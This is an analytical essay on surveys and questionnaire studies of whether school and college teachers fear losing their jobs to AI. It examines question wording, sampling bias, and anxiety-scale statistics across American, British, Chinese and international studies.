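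The 51% figure is about "society", which covers everything from elections to loneliness, and a teacher may well have been thinking of pupils, so it does not show that half of teachers fear for their jobs. EdChoice and Morning Consult also asked teachers about AI programs in class (38% supported them and 55% were opposed), pupils' use of AI for schoolwork (65% opposed it), AI's effect on pupils' learning that year (42% were extremely or very concerned) and how far schools need to change. Their report has no question, in its pages on AI or on the profession, about whether AI will affect the number of teachers.

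The drop in teachers' willingness to recommend teaching, reported in the profession pages, isn't evidence that they fear losing their jobs to AI. Teachers rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend teaching to a friend or relative. The share answering 9 or 10 minus the share answering 0 to 6 fell from −18 in March 2025 to −29 in April 2026, while AI spread quickly through schools. But the question doesn't mention AI, and teachers have many other reasons not to recommend the job, including pay and pupils' behaviour. The timing doesn't fit well either, since slightly fewer teachers gave a 9 or 10 in April 2024, when AI was much less common in schools, than in April 2026. Asked to choose between "hopeful" and "fearful" to describe their feelings about the future, 67% of teachers in the same poll chose "hopeful" and 15% chose "fearful".

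EdChoice's poll is weaker evidence about teachers as a whole than Ipsos', although its sample is nearly twice as large. Morning Consult filled quotas for age and teaching experience from people willing to take online surveys, rather than sampling at random, and then weighted the answers. The stated margin of error, plus or minus 3.05 points, is the figure for a random sample of 1,031 with no design effect. It can't account for ways in which teachers who join online panels differ from those who don't. EdChoice's *Spring Teacher Survey* (2026) nevertheless describes the sample as "nationally representative". A ten-point gap between teachers and the public is probably real, but a difference of three or four points in this poll would mean little.

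### Surveys without a question about jobs

The best American sample for measuring the fear is RAND's randomly recruited panel of public school teachers. Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Closing the Expectations Gap* (2026) surveyed 2,069 teachers from this panel in February and March 2026. With that many teachers and similar weighting, the margin of error on a result of 20% would be about 2 points instead of 4. But the survey's AI questions were about guidance. It found that 82% of teachers had received no formal guidance on using AI for any of ten tasks, and 34% had received no guidance of any kind. The share with no guidance was 58% for grading and feedback and 69% for one-to-one teaching. Teachers might fear losing these tasks most, and most teachers are deciding for themselves whether to give them up. The report also covers whether teachers plan to stay in the profession, which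 it links to how realistic they find their schools' expectations, but not whether they expect to lose their jobs. RAND's own reports on AI in schools have dealt mainly with use, training and policy.

The largest international survey is TALIS, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs every few years with teachers of pupils aged roughly 11 to 15. The 2024 round included statements about AI's benefits and concerns about its use. According to the OECD's report, about seven in ten teachers believed that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own, and about four in ten believed that it may amplify biases, reinforce students' misconceptions or put private data at risk. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Education International, the worldwide federation of teachers' unions, adds that 66% thought AI makes inappropriate or incorrect recommendations. Neither publication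 gives any results about jobs.

Other TALIS questions could also have covered this fear but did not. The American questionnaire, in the National Center for Education Statistics' *TALIS 2024 Main Study Data Collection*, has teachers rate how important it is to them that "teaching is a secure job", so the OECD regards security as part of the job's appeal. It then lists sixteen sources of stress, including marking, paperwork, abuse from pupils and natural disasters, but not the possibility of losing the job. The five reasons offered for leaving within five years are a different post in education, a job elsewhere, further study, family and retirement. These cover teachers who choose to leave or retire, not those who lose their jobs. This was reasonable in a questionnaire written when most countries were short of teachers, but a teacher who expected software to replace her could not have reported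 it in these answers.

TALIS does show that teachers' use and views of AI vary widely between countries. About 75% of teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had used it in their work, compared with fewer than 20% in France and Japan. The share who agreed that AI helps to write or improve lesson plans ranged from 18% in France to 91% in Viet Nam. Given these differences, the American figure of 20% may not hold in other countries.

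In England, the National Education Union surveyed its members in February 2026, a week after the government announced a trial of AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. The union's *State of education* reports that 14% of teachers supported the plan, 49% opposed it and 36% had no view. The published results include no question on whether teachers will lose their jobs to AI, but this one comes closer than most because tutoring is paid work. One member called AI tutoring "just another cost-cutting tool" and a way to avoid paying for enough staff. The other published comments were mostly about pupils, who members thought would lack motivation or human contact. A teacher might oppose the plan for either reason, and the union chose which comments to print. Not all of its members are teachers, though it weighted the results to match the government's census of school staff.

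Teacher Tapp, a British company, asks more than 10,000 teachers three questions a day through a phone app. In its surveys from November and December 2025, reported in Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, 12% of teachers in England had never used AI for schoolwork. Their reasons included unreliable information (56%), cheating and plagiarism (46%), pupils' overreliance on AI (46%), and the time it takes to check the output (35%). Protecting teachers' jobs is not among the reasons Wespieser reports, but teachers presumably chose from a list, which may not have included it.

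Open questions show which worries teachers raise without being prompted. EdTech Hub (2025) reports that 42% of the teachers in its survey who named a problem or worry about AI mentioned its effect on students' thinking. Ipsos also asked teachers to describe their biggest concern in their own words, but did not tabulate the answers with its other results. Those answers would be a better measure of how often teachers worry about their jobs than the 20% who agreed with a pollster's statement.

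### What the public expects

The public is more pessimistic about teaching jobs than teachers seem to be. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (2025) found that 43% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for teachers over the next twenty years, compared with 31% of the AI experts surveyed.

| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | AI experts expecting fewer jobs |
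|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

The public thought teachers were more at risk than truck drivers or lawyers, while the experts thought they were less at risk. Pew doesn't explain the difference, but perhaps people had seen ChatGPT do homework and had not seen AI drive a truck. The experts were less likely than the public to think AI would reduce the number of teachers, and more likely to expect it to have a positive effect in schools over the same period (61% against 24%). They may have pictured AI helping teachers, while the public pictured it replacing them.

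People have become more pessimistic about jobs since Pew collected the public's answers in August 2024. The share expecting AI to mean fewer jobs of all kinds in the United States over twenty years rose from 64% then to 71% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Over the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, from 51% to 52%, so the added worry seems to be about work in particular. Pew's published results for 2026 have no new figure for teachers, but the 43% has very likely risen.

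The polling company Survation surveyed 1,251 British parents in December 2025 for a group of ten education unions. According to the Association of Educational Psychologists, one of the ten, 44% picked out reduced teacher autonomy and professional judgement as a concern. This is a worry about deskilling, which the big surveys of teachers have mostly not asked about.

The public's 43% and teachers' 20% are hard to compare because Pew and Ipsos asked different questions, nearly two years apart. Some of the gap could still reflect denial among teachers or ignorance among the public. Pew let people choose between more jobs, fewer jobs and not much difference, while Ipsos asked teachers to agree or disagree with a single statement. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so a question in Pew's form might have produced an even lower figure from teachers. But Ipsos asked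 about the need for teachers, and asking about the number of jobs, as Pew did, could easily have produced a higher one.

### How the wording changes the answer

The word "need" in the Ipsos statement is ambiguous. A teacher who thinks children will always need teachers should disagree with the statement, even if she expects her district to buy software and cut teaching jobs. The 47% who disagreed strongly may therefore include some who were defending the value of teachers rather than predicting their numbers. Asking whether schools will employ fewer teachers because of AI would separate these two views, and would probably get more agreement.

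"Replace" is a stronger word still. Debbie Critchfield, Idaho's superintendent of public instruction, told ABC News that "in no universe" did she think AI would replace a teacher. In the same Good Morning America report, Eric Jenkins, Indiana's 2024 teacher of the year, suggested that AI could replace "some parts" of teaching. The two may not disagree. Few people can imagine a machine doing everything a teacher does, so a large, reassuring majority will say no when asked whether AI will replace teachers. Their answers won't show how many teachers expect smaller staff cuts, such as a school going from fifty staff to forty-eight.

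Teachers may also see less risk to their own jobs than to their profession. The 64% of American adults who expected fewer jobs in August 2024 were answering about the whole country. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that when Pew asked workers about their own prospects, only about a third thought AI would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. The two groups differ, since many adults don't work, but people generally rate a danger as greater for others than for themselves. If teachers did so to the same extent, about one in ten would expect AI to damage their own prospects. That is a guess based on other people's answers, and the share might well be lower among teachers with tenure.

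The figure is higher when the question includes the family. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, as Konduparty reported for The American Bazaar. People can worry about losing a job even if they think it unlikely, and in a household with two earners the question covers two jobs.

| What people were asked about | Who answered | Share agreeing or worried |
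|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in the US over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | US adults, 2026 | 71% |
| Oneself or a household member losing work (Konduparty) | US adults, 2026 | 53% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | US adults, 2024 | 43% |
| Fewer job opportunities for oneself in the long run (Lin and Parker) | US workers | About a third |
| Less need for teachers eventually (Ipsos) | US schoolteachers, 2026 | 20% |

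The word "eventually" in the Ipsos statement also sets no end date, so a teacher could agree while expecting nothing to happen before she retires. The share of teachers who expect it soon must therefore be below 20%. For a teacher of 25, though, "eventually" may fall within her own career, so her yes is closer to a fear for her own job. Ipsos has not published the answers by age.

Surveys can even present nearly the same prediction as good news. In April 2025, half of the teachers surveyed for Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Unlocking Six Weeks a Year With AI* (2025) agreed that AI will reduce teachers' workload, which Gallup had included in a list of possible benefits. Teachers evidently don't equate less work per teacher with less need for teachers, as a finance director might, or at least they expect to keep the time that AI saves them.

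The answers a survey offers can affect its results as much as the question does. Gallup let teachers say that they neither favoured nor opposed AI tools in schools, and 28% were opposed. A year later, EdChoice and Morning Consult asked about AI programs in teachers' own classes without offering a middle option, and 55% were opposed. Opposition had probably grown in between, since EdChoice recorded an 8-point fall in support after autumn 2025, but much of the difference must come from teachers who would have chosen a middle option. Ipsos had no middle option for its statement about jobs either, only "don't know". Some of the 16% who agreed somewhat, and of the 21% who disagreed somewhat, may not have had much of an opinion.

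Surveys disagree about how many teachers in England already use AI for marking. The National Education Union found that 7% do. Wespieser, using data from less than three months earlier, gives 46% of those who have used AI, which would be about 40% of all teachers. Wespieser's summary leaves marking out of its list of common uses, so the 46% may be an error, or it may count anyone who has ever tried it. It would be rash to put much weight on small differences in how many teachers fear AI while estimates of how many use it for marking are this far apart.

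The figure most likely to mislead comes from TPT (formerly Teachers Pay Teachers), an online marketplace where teachers sell lesson resources to each other. Kelly's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* reports that TPT polled 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff around the world, and 93% did not believe that AI alone could meet their needs or replace the resources they make or buy. This question was about teaching materials, so the answers don't show whether teachers expect to keep their jobs.

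TPT itself blurred the difference between replacing teachers' materials and replacing teachers. Its blog post on the survey concluded that educators "do not believe it can replace the experience or creativity of teachers", which could easily be misreported as 93% of teachers thinking AI can't replace them. TPT loses business if teachers make their worksheets with AI, so it had a reason to ask about materials and to like the answer. If many respondents were TPT customers, they were probably also more attached than most to resources made by teachers. Ipsos' 68% is a better measure of how many teachers reject the idea that AI will reduce the need for them.

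## What surveys of college teachers find

In a 2026 survey of college teachers in 35 countries, 53% were not concerned that "AI is becoming a threat to my job", 13% were, and the rest were neutral. Young mathematicians hoping for university careers are far more worried. In a survey that autumn, about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Nearly all of these figures come from people who chose to take part, so they are less reliable than Ipsos' figures for schoolteachers.

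### Fear for their own jobs

The 35-country figures come from the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), which gathered answers from 18,114 college teachers. The council is a membership organisation for universities.

| "AI is becoming a threat to my job" | All regions | Asia-Pacific | US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned at all | 28% | 20% | 35% |
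| Not concerned | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| Neutral | 34% | 31% | 23% |
| Concerned | 8% | 13% | 9% |
| Very concerned | 5% | 7% | 6% |

Teachers in the US and Canada differ from teachers worldwide mainly in choosing the neutral answer less often. More of them dismiss the threat (61% according to the chart, although the text says 65%), but slightly more are also concerned (15%, compared with 13% worldwide). The council nevertheless describes them as the least worried.

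These figures aren't directly comparable with the 20% of American schoolteachers who expect AI to reduce the need for teachers. The council asked about the respondent's own job, not the whole profession. Its statement was also in the present tense, so a lecturer who expects trouble in ten years could reasonably disagree with it. The council offered a neutral answer, which a third of college teachers chose, but Ipsos didn't.

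Disliking AI and fearing for one's job seem to be quite separate. In the US and Canada, 55% of college teachers said AI poses a serious risk to human intellectual development, compared with 29% in Asia-Pacific, where 57% were excited about AI. Yet concern about jobs was higher in Asia-Pacific. One possible reason is that lecturers who think AI harms students' thinking also think it a poor substitute for a lecturer. Teachers in Asia-Pacific were also more likely to use AI in their teaching (82% against 54%), so more of them had seen what it can do. But these are regional averages, so they can't show whether the same individuals were both excited and worried.

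The council reports that 51% of college teachers dismissed the threat in 2025, almost the same share as in 2026. The earlier survey, summarised in *What Faculty Want* (2025), had only 1,681 respondents at 52 institutions. The two samples differ so much that a real change of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Older studies also found little fear of replacement. In *Generative AI and Teachers* (2024), Pettersson, Hult and colleagues surveyed 67 teachers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. Asked whether AI would replace teachers in their subject if it kept developing as it had, 85% said no, 10% were unsure and 4% said yes. The three who said yes were all men in the department that covers computer science, electrical engineering and space technology. Three people are too few to show whether they answered this way because they understood the technology better than their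 colleagues. In *Will generative AI replace teachers in higher education?* (2024), Chan and Tsi compared the views of students and teachers in Hong Kong soon after ChatGPT came out. Most in both groups thought human teachers had qualities, such as creativity and emotion, that AI could not replace.

In *AI and Job Security in the University of Oklahoma Research Paper*, Nogwanya and Olayemi (2026) set out to measure job security itself, but their survey of the university's engineering college, which has about 180 staff, received only 13 replies. Three respondents somewhat agreed that they worried about AI taking important parts of their job, and none fully agreed. Six suspected that the university might embrace AI in a way that made their job harder, and ten suspected that students relied on AI more than on their professors or teaching assistants.

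Near the end of the survey, the professors responded to a similar statement with the wording reversed, that they had "no real worries" about AI replacing parts of their job. Nogwanya and Olayemi report that average worry rose from 2.38 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, and suggest that the questions in between had made the professors think harder about the risk. However, the answers listed in the paper average 2.69 for the second statement. Based on those answers, the number of worried professors rose from three to four.

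The few professors interviewed felt fairly secure. One reasoned that AI could not advance knowledge, so "it's not a threat to people whose jobs are to advance knowledge". But AI now advances knowledge in mathematics, at least, and young researchers there are much less confident.

### Pay, workload and having a say

Large American surveys of college teachers have often focused on students and teaching methods. College Board (2026) surveyed more than 3,000 college teachers, and its announcement led with their fears for students' writing and critical thinking. Ithaka S+R's *How Are Faculty Using Generative AI in the Classroom?* presents answers from 2,654 instructors about how they teach with AI.

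The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which is both a professional association and a union, looked more closely at working conditions. Its committee on AI regards job losses as a possible threat to the profession. For *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), the committee emailed 5,000 randomly chosen members three times in December 2024. About 500 replied, and they came from nearly 200 campuses, according to Insight Into Academia's *AAUP Report Urges Faculty Oversight in AI Adoption Across Higher Education*.

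The committee found that large majorities of union members thought it was important to improve job security and wages as AI spreads. Few would disagree even without AI, and the report includes no figure for how many expect to lose their own jobs. According to the report, academic workers are worried about declining wages and about colleges relying more on temporary contracts.

Some of the report's numbers are also inconsistent. The share who thought better job security and wages important is "at least 95 percent" in one passage and 87% in another. The report gives both 76% and 38% as the share who said AI had worsened their enthusiasm for the job, and both 40% and 20% for academic freedom. The figures for pay equity are closer, at 30% and 27%, so roughly three in ten respondents probably thought AI had made pay less fair. The enthusiasm figures are of little use without an explanation for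 the difference.

The AAUP says that AI has added to teachers' workloads, partly through compulsory training, but it doesn't give a percentage. Other surveys have had results more favourable to AI. In the Digital Education Council's survey, 63% of college teachers who use AI in their teaching said it reduced the time they spend on routine tasks. Among those in the US and Canada, 40% agreed and 33% disagreed. The survey asked only users about this, and they presumably include few of the teachers for whom AI mainly creates extra work.

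In the AAUP survey, 71% of respondents said that administrators overwhelmingly lead decisions about AI, and 15% said their college required them to use it. This matters for jobs because administrators also set class sizes and decide whether to refill a post. The committee wants colleges to promise not to use AI as a pretext for moving tenure-track posts to temporary contracts, and it wants union chapters to bargain for such protections.

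College teachers expect AI to change their work. In the council's survey, 66% expected significant or transformative change to their role. In the United States, *The AI Challenge* (2026), a survey of 1,057 college teachers by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities, found that 86% thought AI was likely to affect the work and role of people who teach in higher education. A professor who expects to spend less time writing slides would have said yes to this, so the figure doesn't measure fear of job loss, and the survey had no question about losing one's own job.

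Its results on marking are more informative about the loss of tasks to AI. Only 11% of respondents had ever used AI to grade students' work, and 71% said that a college teacher who graded essays with AI would be cheating. That attitude, while it lasts, probably protects marking from automation more than any weakness in the software does.

College teachers could also lose their jobs if AI makes degrees less valuable. Fewer students would pay for a degree, and colleges would need fewer teachers, however well they teach. In the same survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to damage the integrity and value of degrees, and 39% expected it to diminish the role of colleges in society, while 13% expected it to enhance that role.

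### Research careers in mathematics

Academic mathematicians usually both teach and do research, and AI has recently become very good at the research. In May 2026 it disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and in September it produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey that asked graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) how they felt about this. Between 17 September and 8 October, the survey received 268 responses from people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of the responses came from graduate students.

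Of the 266 people who answered the question, 186 (69.9%) said the probability of their continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the survey's charts that 9% said the probability had risen. It also reports that 76% expected AI to make it harder for them to get a tenure-track job, while 7% expected it to be easier.

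The 69.9% includes everyone whose chance of staying fell, even if only from 90% to 85%, so it is not the share who plan to leave. It also combines people who fear that nobody will hire them with people who might not want the job any more. One respondent didn't enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave. According to Romero, 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI. Some of the 186 would therefore be giving up a career still open to them because AI had made it less appealing.

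Almost all the answers also predate 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. The share could have risen since then, although one respondent thought many mathematicians were grieving and would feel better with time.

The number of teaching posts depends mainly on enrolment and class sizes, but young researchers also fear for their prospects because these depend on publishing new results, which AI can now produce. One respondent asked Brandenberger and colleagues how hiring committees would know who was clever if an AI could replicate the candidates' papers. Others had stopped discussing unfinished work, or had avoided well-known problems, in case someone using AI reached the result first.

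Universities can also cut research jobs without disrupting any classes. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between paying 40,000 a year for a postdoc and giving a professor 2,000 worth of AI use. Administrators can't replace a lecturer who has 200 students to teach on Monday morning in the same way, at least while students expect a person to teach them. Established professors are much safer than either group. Another respondent said nobody is going to fire a professor who has had tenure for 30 years.

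Some of the young mathematicians saw teaching as the safer part of their job. One wrote that specialising in it "may buy better job security", and another hoped that universities would start to hire people for their ability to explain difficult ideas. Others doubted that anyone would pay for this on a large scale. Teaching jobs also depend on enrolment, and one respondent could think of only one argument for persuading a high school student to take a mathematics degree, which was that other degrees might be no safer from AI.

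### What self-selection does to the percentages

When teachers choose whether to answer a survey, the results can make a fear look much more common than it is. Suppose that 200 of a university's 1,000 teachers, or 20%, fear losing their jobs to AI. If 15% of the fearful teachers answer a survey about AI but only 5% of the others do, the university gets 30 replies from the fearful and 40 from everyone else, so 43% of respondents are afraid. At the same response rates, a university ten times as large would get ten times as many replies but still find 43%.

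| Survey | How people came to take part | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Education Council | Through participating universities | 18,114 |
| Elon University and AAC&U | From a list of college teachers that the two organisations compiled | 1,057 |
| AAUP | From a random draw of 5,000 members | About 500 |
| Brandenberger and colleagues | Through email lists, group chats and word of mouth | 268 |
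| Pettersson and colleagues | Through a link sent to all teachers in several departments | 67 |
| Nogwanya and Olayemi | From an engineering college with about 180 staff | 13 |

Of these surveys, the AAUP's has the best design for studying its own members, because it chose whom to invite at random. But about 90% of those invited didn't reply, so the respondents still selected themselves, and many college teachers don't belong to the AAUP. The Digital Education Council's sample is very large but covers only universities that chose to take part, such as the University of Kansas, according to the KU Center for Teaching Excellence's *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*. Elon University and AAC&U call their survey "non-scientific" and say it doesn't represent college teachers in general.

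The mathematics survey is probably the most vulnerable to this problem. Nobody knows how many people saw the form. Brandenberger and colleagues, who also warn against treating the survey as rigorous, presented it as a chance for young researchers to voice their concerns, which would attract people who had some. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who had already left mathematics were less likely to be on a department's email list. The true share is probably below 70%, but if few people in the field were worried, only a very lopsided response could have produced that figure.

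### Differences by contract and subject

College teachers on temporary contracts, who have the most reason to worry, are under-represented in some of these surveys. Only 26% of respondents to the Elon and AAC&U survey were instructors without tenure, compared with roughly two-thirds of all American college teachers. If, for example, 10% of tenured and tenure-track teachers and 30% of the others feared for their jobs, a sample like Elon's would give an overall figure of about 15% instead of the true 23% or so.

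The AAUP survey comes closest to comparing teachers by type of contract. Almost all the part-time members who replied said job security and wages needed to improve, and almost all the part-timers and librarians said AI was making most aspects of their work worse. The report doesn't say how many of them replied, and near-unanimity means less in a small group. At Oklahoma, everyone who answered the survey was a professor or assistant professor. Nogwanya and Olayemi concluded that adjuncts, who teach part-time, might have been a better group to ask.

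Most of the figures by subject are about students' job prospects, which affect teachers too because students may avoid a subject they don't think will lead to a job. According to the full report on the Elon and AAC&U survey (Watson and Rainie, 2026), 49% of college teachers expected AI to do their students' careers more harm than good over the next five years. The figure was 66% in the arts and humanities.

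Students in the humanities and social sciences were also among the most worried in the Digital Education Council's survey. In the US and Canada, 52% of them feared that AI would reduce job opportunities in their field by the time they graduated. Only 25% of education students there had the same fear, the lowest share for any subject. The figure for education students was 21% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 43% in Asia-Pacific, where students in most other subjects were even more worried. Many education students are future schoolteachers, and if they keep enrolling, the college teachers who train them may have safer jobs than their colleagues in the humanities.

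## Questionnaire studies of anxiety about being replaced

Teachers who score higher on questionnaires about AI anxiety tend to be less engaged and less happy at work. Most of the recent studies come from China, where average scores are slightly above the middle of the scale. The questionnaires often mix fear of replacement with other worries, such as having to learn new software. The studies of teachers also can't show whether anxiety causes the lower engagement.

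Replacement anxiety here means fear that AI will take over one's job, measured by a set of questionnaire items. Each teacher gets a score, so researchers can see what correlates with a high score.

### How ratings become a score

Many of these studies use the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2019 and which isn't specific to teachers. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes the scale's 21 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eight are about learning to use AI, six about job replacement, four about the risks AI poses to society, and three about human-like AI, such as humanoid robots.

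The replacement items are closer to a poll question about jobs in general than to one about the respondent's own job. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives the example "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job". A short version of the scale, in *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers*, includes an item about whether AI "might replace humans". A professor who feels completely secure in their own job but worries that AI will replace translators could agree with both.

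Wu and Wee (2026), in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, gave the full scale to 350 teachers at a university in Sichuan, China, in autumn 2025. The teachers' ratings of the six statements about replacement averaged 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral (an average total of 25.49 out of 42). They were a little more anxious about learning to use AI (4.46) and about its risks to society (4.50).

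Wu and Wee report that the scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.22, so about 27% of the teachers would have averaged 5 ("somewhat agree") or more on the replacement items. That is about twice the 13% of college teachers in the Digital Education Council's survey who were concerned about their own jobs, but the difference in wording could easily explain the gap.

Researchers also report a scale's reliability, which is how consistently its items measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. With *k* items whose answers have an average correlation of *r̄* with each other, its standardized form is:

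$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Alpha is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly, and researchers usually accept values above about 0.7. Wang and Wang's six replacement items had an alpha of 0.917 in their original study, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.65. In Sichuan the alpha was 0.84, which implies an average correlation of about 0.47, so a teacher's answer to one replacement item predicted their answers to the others less well.

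Alpha also rises with the number of items. With the same average correlation of 0.47, a 21-item scale would have an alpha of about 0.95. A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures what its name suggests. Six statements about robots taking factory jobs could have an excellent alpha, but they would be weak evidence of whether a teacher fears losing her own job.

*Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak, 2025) describes a different scale with the same name, developed with 219 graduate students and academics in Saudi Arabia. Its four parts cover inaccurate output, plagiarism, missing guidelines and the loss of research skills. The last is a fear of deskilling, but none of the four is about losing a job.

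### Scores that combine several fears

*The relationship between AI anxiety and work engagement among early childhood teachers* (Cui, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AI anxiety score of 4.37 out of 7 among 933 kindergarten teachers in Guangdong, in southern China. The score combines six items about learning and replacement, so a teacher could score quite high just by finding new software hard to keep up with. One of the replacement items, "I feel anxious working with AI that is smarter than me", doesn't mention jobs. An average of 4.37 for replacement anxiety alone would be surprising, because teachers of young children have some of the lowest exposure scores in education.

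Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Educational anxiety triggered by artificial intelligence technology*, surveyed 363 Chinese schoolteachers. Only one of their three anxiety items is about replacement, and it concerns AI gradually taking over some or even core teaching functions, not teachers losing their jobs. The other two are about using the technology and about teaching effectively.

Chinese university teachers of English as a foreign language (EFL) appear to be much more afraid. *The study of Chinese EFL teachers' emotions in the digital transformation* (Wu and Hua, 2026) surveyed 296 of them, and fear averaged 3.77 on a five-point scale, higher than anger or sadness. The article links the three highest-scoring fear items to themes from interviews, but it doesn't print the seven items, so readers can't check how many are about replacement.

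| Fear item | Average out of 5 | Theme from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fear 3 | 3.97 | Lack of time to keep up with new platforms |
| Fear 6 | 3.87 | AI and job stability |
| Fear 1 | 3.78 | Pressure from colleagues who are better with technology |

The top item seems to be about time, and the 3.77 is best read as a measure of general fear of digital change. Fear 6 probably reflects worry about jobs, but without its text we can't tell whether teachers were agreeing that they might lose their own jobs. Only 3 of the 16 teachers interviewed mentioned job stability. Joy averaged 4.07 in the same survey, so many teachers must have reported both joy and fear.

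Wu and Wee's Sichuan study is more useful here because it reports scores for the replacement items separately. Women averaged 4.62 on these items and men 3.77, so men on average leaned towards disagreeing. Older teachers were less anxious than younger ones about learning to use AI, but age had no clear relationship with replacement anxiety.

The results by teaching subject are unreliable. Wu and Wee write that replacement anxiety was highest among humanities and social science teachers and lowest among computer scientists, but their table of comparisons shows the opposite order. The text is probably right, since it matches the order for total anxiety, where the text and table agree. The sample also included only 18 computer scientists.

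### Links to engagement and well-being

Anxiety about AI goes with lower engagement, lower well-being and less confidence in using AI.

| Study | Anxiety measure | What it goes with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Learning and replacement combined | Work engagement | −0.32 |
| Wan and colleagues | Three AI worries combined | Professional well-being | −0.39 |
| Wu and Wee | Replacement items only | Confidence in using AI | −0.41 |
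| Wu and Wee | All 21 items | Confidence in using AI | −0.59 |

Among the kindergarten teachers, anxiety and engagement share about 10% of their variation (the square of their correlation), so most of the differences in engagement are unrelated to AI anxiety.

Cui and colleagues try to explain the link with a mediation model, which proposes that one thing affects another by changing something in between. They suggest that anxious teachers do less "job crafting", which means adjusting their own tasks, their working relationships or how they think about the job, and that this makes them less engaged. If anxiety changes job crafting by *a*, and job crafting changes engagement by *b* among equally anxious teachers, the indirect effect is *a* times *b*:

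$$a \times b = -0.457 \times 0.133 = -0.061$$

On average, a teacher who is one standard deviation more anxious than another does 0.457 standard deviations less job crafting. Each standard deviation of job crafting goes with 0.133 standard deviations more engagement. Multiplying the two figures gives a drop in engagement of 0.061 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point engagement scale.

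The study itself gives the indirect effect as −0.051, apparently because it uses the questionnaires' own units. The direct effect, the part of the link that doesn't run through job crafting, is −0.248. The total is −0.299, and job crafting accounts for about 17% of it. Even if the model is correct, most of the link between anxiety and engagement must have some other explanation.

The moderator in this study, meaning the factor that makes a link stronger or weaker, is how well teachers feel their employer supports them. For teachers one standard deviation above average on support, *a* was −0.200 and the indirect effect was −0.027. For those one standard deviation below, *a* was −0.546 and the indirect effect was −0.072. Anxious teachers who felt well supported were therefore less likely to stop adapting their work.

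Cui and colleagues recommend AI training as one form of support. This may well be sensible, but their questionnaire measured support with statements about help with problems at work and in daily life, so it can't show that AI training in particular would make a difference, and support from a kind head teacher might matter more.

Wan and colleagues treat anxiety as a mediator rather than a starting variable. Their strongest predictor of well-being is "teaching design autonomy", but its items are about how useful AI is for planning, such as whether it frees teachers from repetitive preparation. Teachers who agreed with these items were less anxious, and less anxious teachers had higher well-being. The indirect effect through anxiety was 0.049 out of a total effect of 0.294. Finding AI useful may reduce teachers' fear of it, but it seems at least as likely that less fearful teachers are readier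 to find it useful.

### Confidence and willingness to use AI

The Sichuan teachers who had more confidence in using AI were less anxious about it, with a correlation of −0.59, or −0.41 for the replacement items alone. This gives some support to the idea that anxiety comes mainly from not knowing how to use AI, in which case training would be an obvious remedy.

Most of the −0.59 seems to arise because men and computer scientists were both more confident and less anxious than their colleagues. Gender, age and subject together explained 60.4% of the variation in total anxiety, and adding confidence raised this only to 61.0%. Wu and Wee accept that confidence can't explain much of the anxiety by itself. Their teachers were also slightly above neutral on both confidence and anxiety, which Wu and Wee call "confident apprehension". This combination is reasonable, since a lecturer who is good at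 using AI may be well placed to see how much of her work it can do.

Wang and Wang, quoted by Alshaibani and colleagues, defined AI anxiety as a fear that "inhibits an individual from interacting with AI". Replacement anxiety may not always have that effect. Wu and Wee cite a study that questioned people four times and found that moderate replacement anxiety could motivate them to learn new skills, but that their intention to learn fell sharply once anxiety passed a certain level. A simple correlation would miss this pattern because the rise and fall would partly cancel out.

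### A course that improved attitudes but not anxiety

The best available test of training is a small study by Sat (2025), *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*. It followed 34 trainee teachers at a university in Türkiye through a 14-week course in autumn 2024. The trainees used ChatGPT and other AI tools to plan, research and write an education project, and filled in Wang and Wang's scale at the beginning and end of the course.

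| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement anxiety (out of 7) | 4.39 | 4.32 |
| Total AI anxiety (out of 7) | 3.69 | 3.74 |
| Attitudes towards AI (out of 5) | 3.36 | 3.83 |
| Acceptance of AI (out of 5) | 3.51 | 3.96 |

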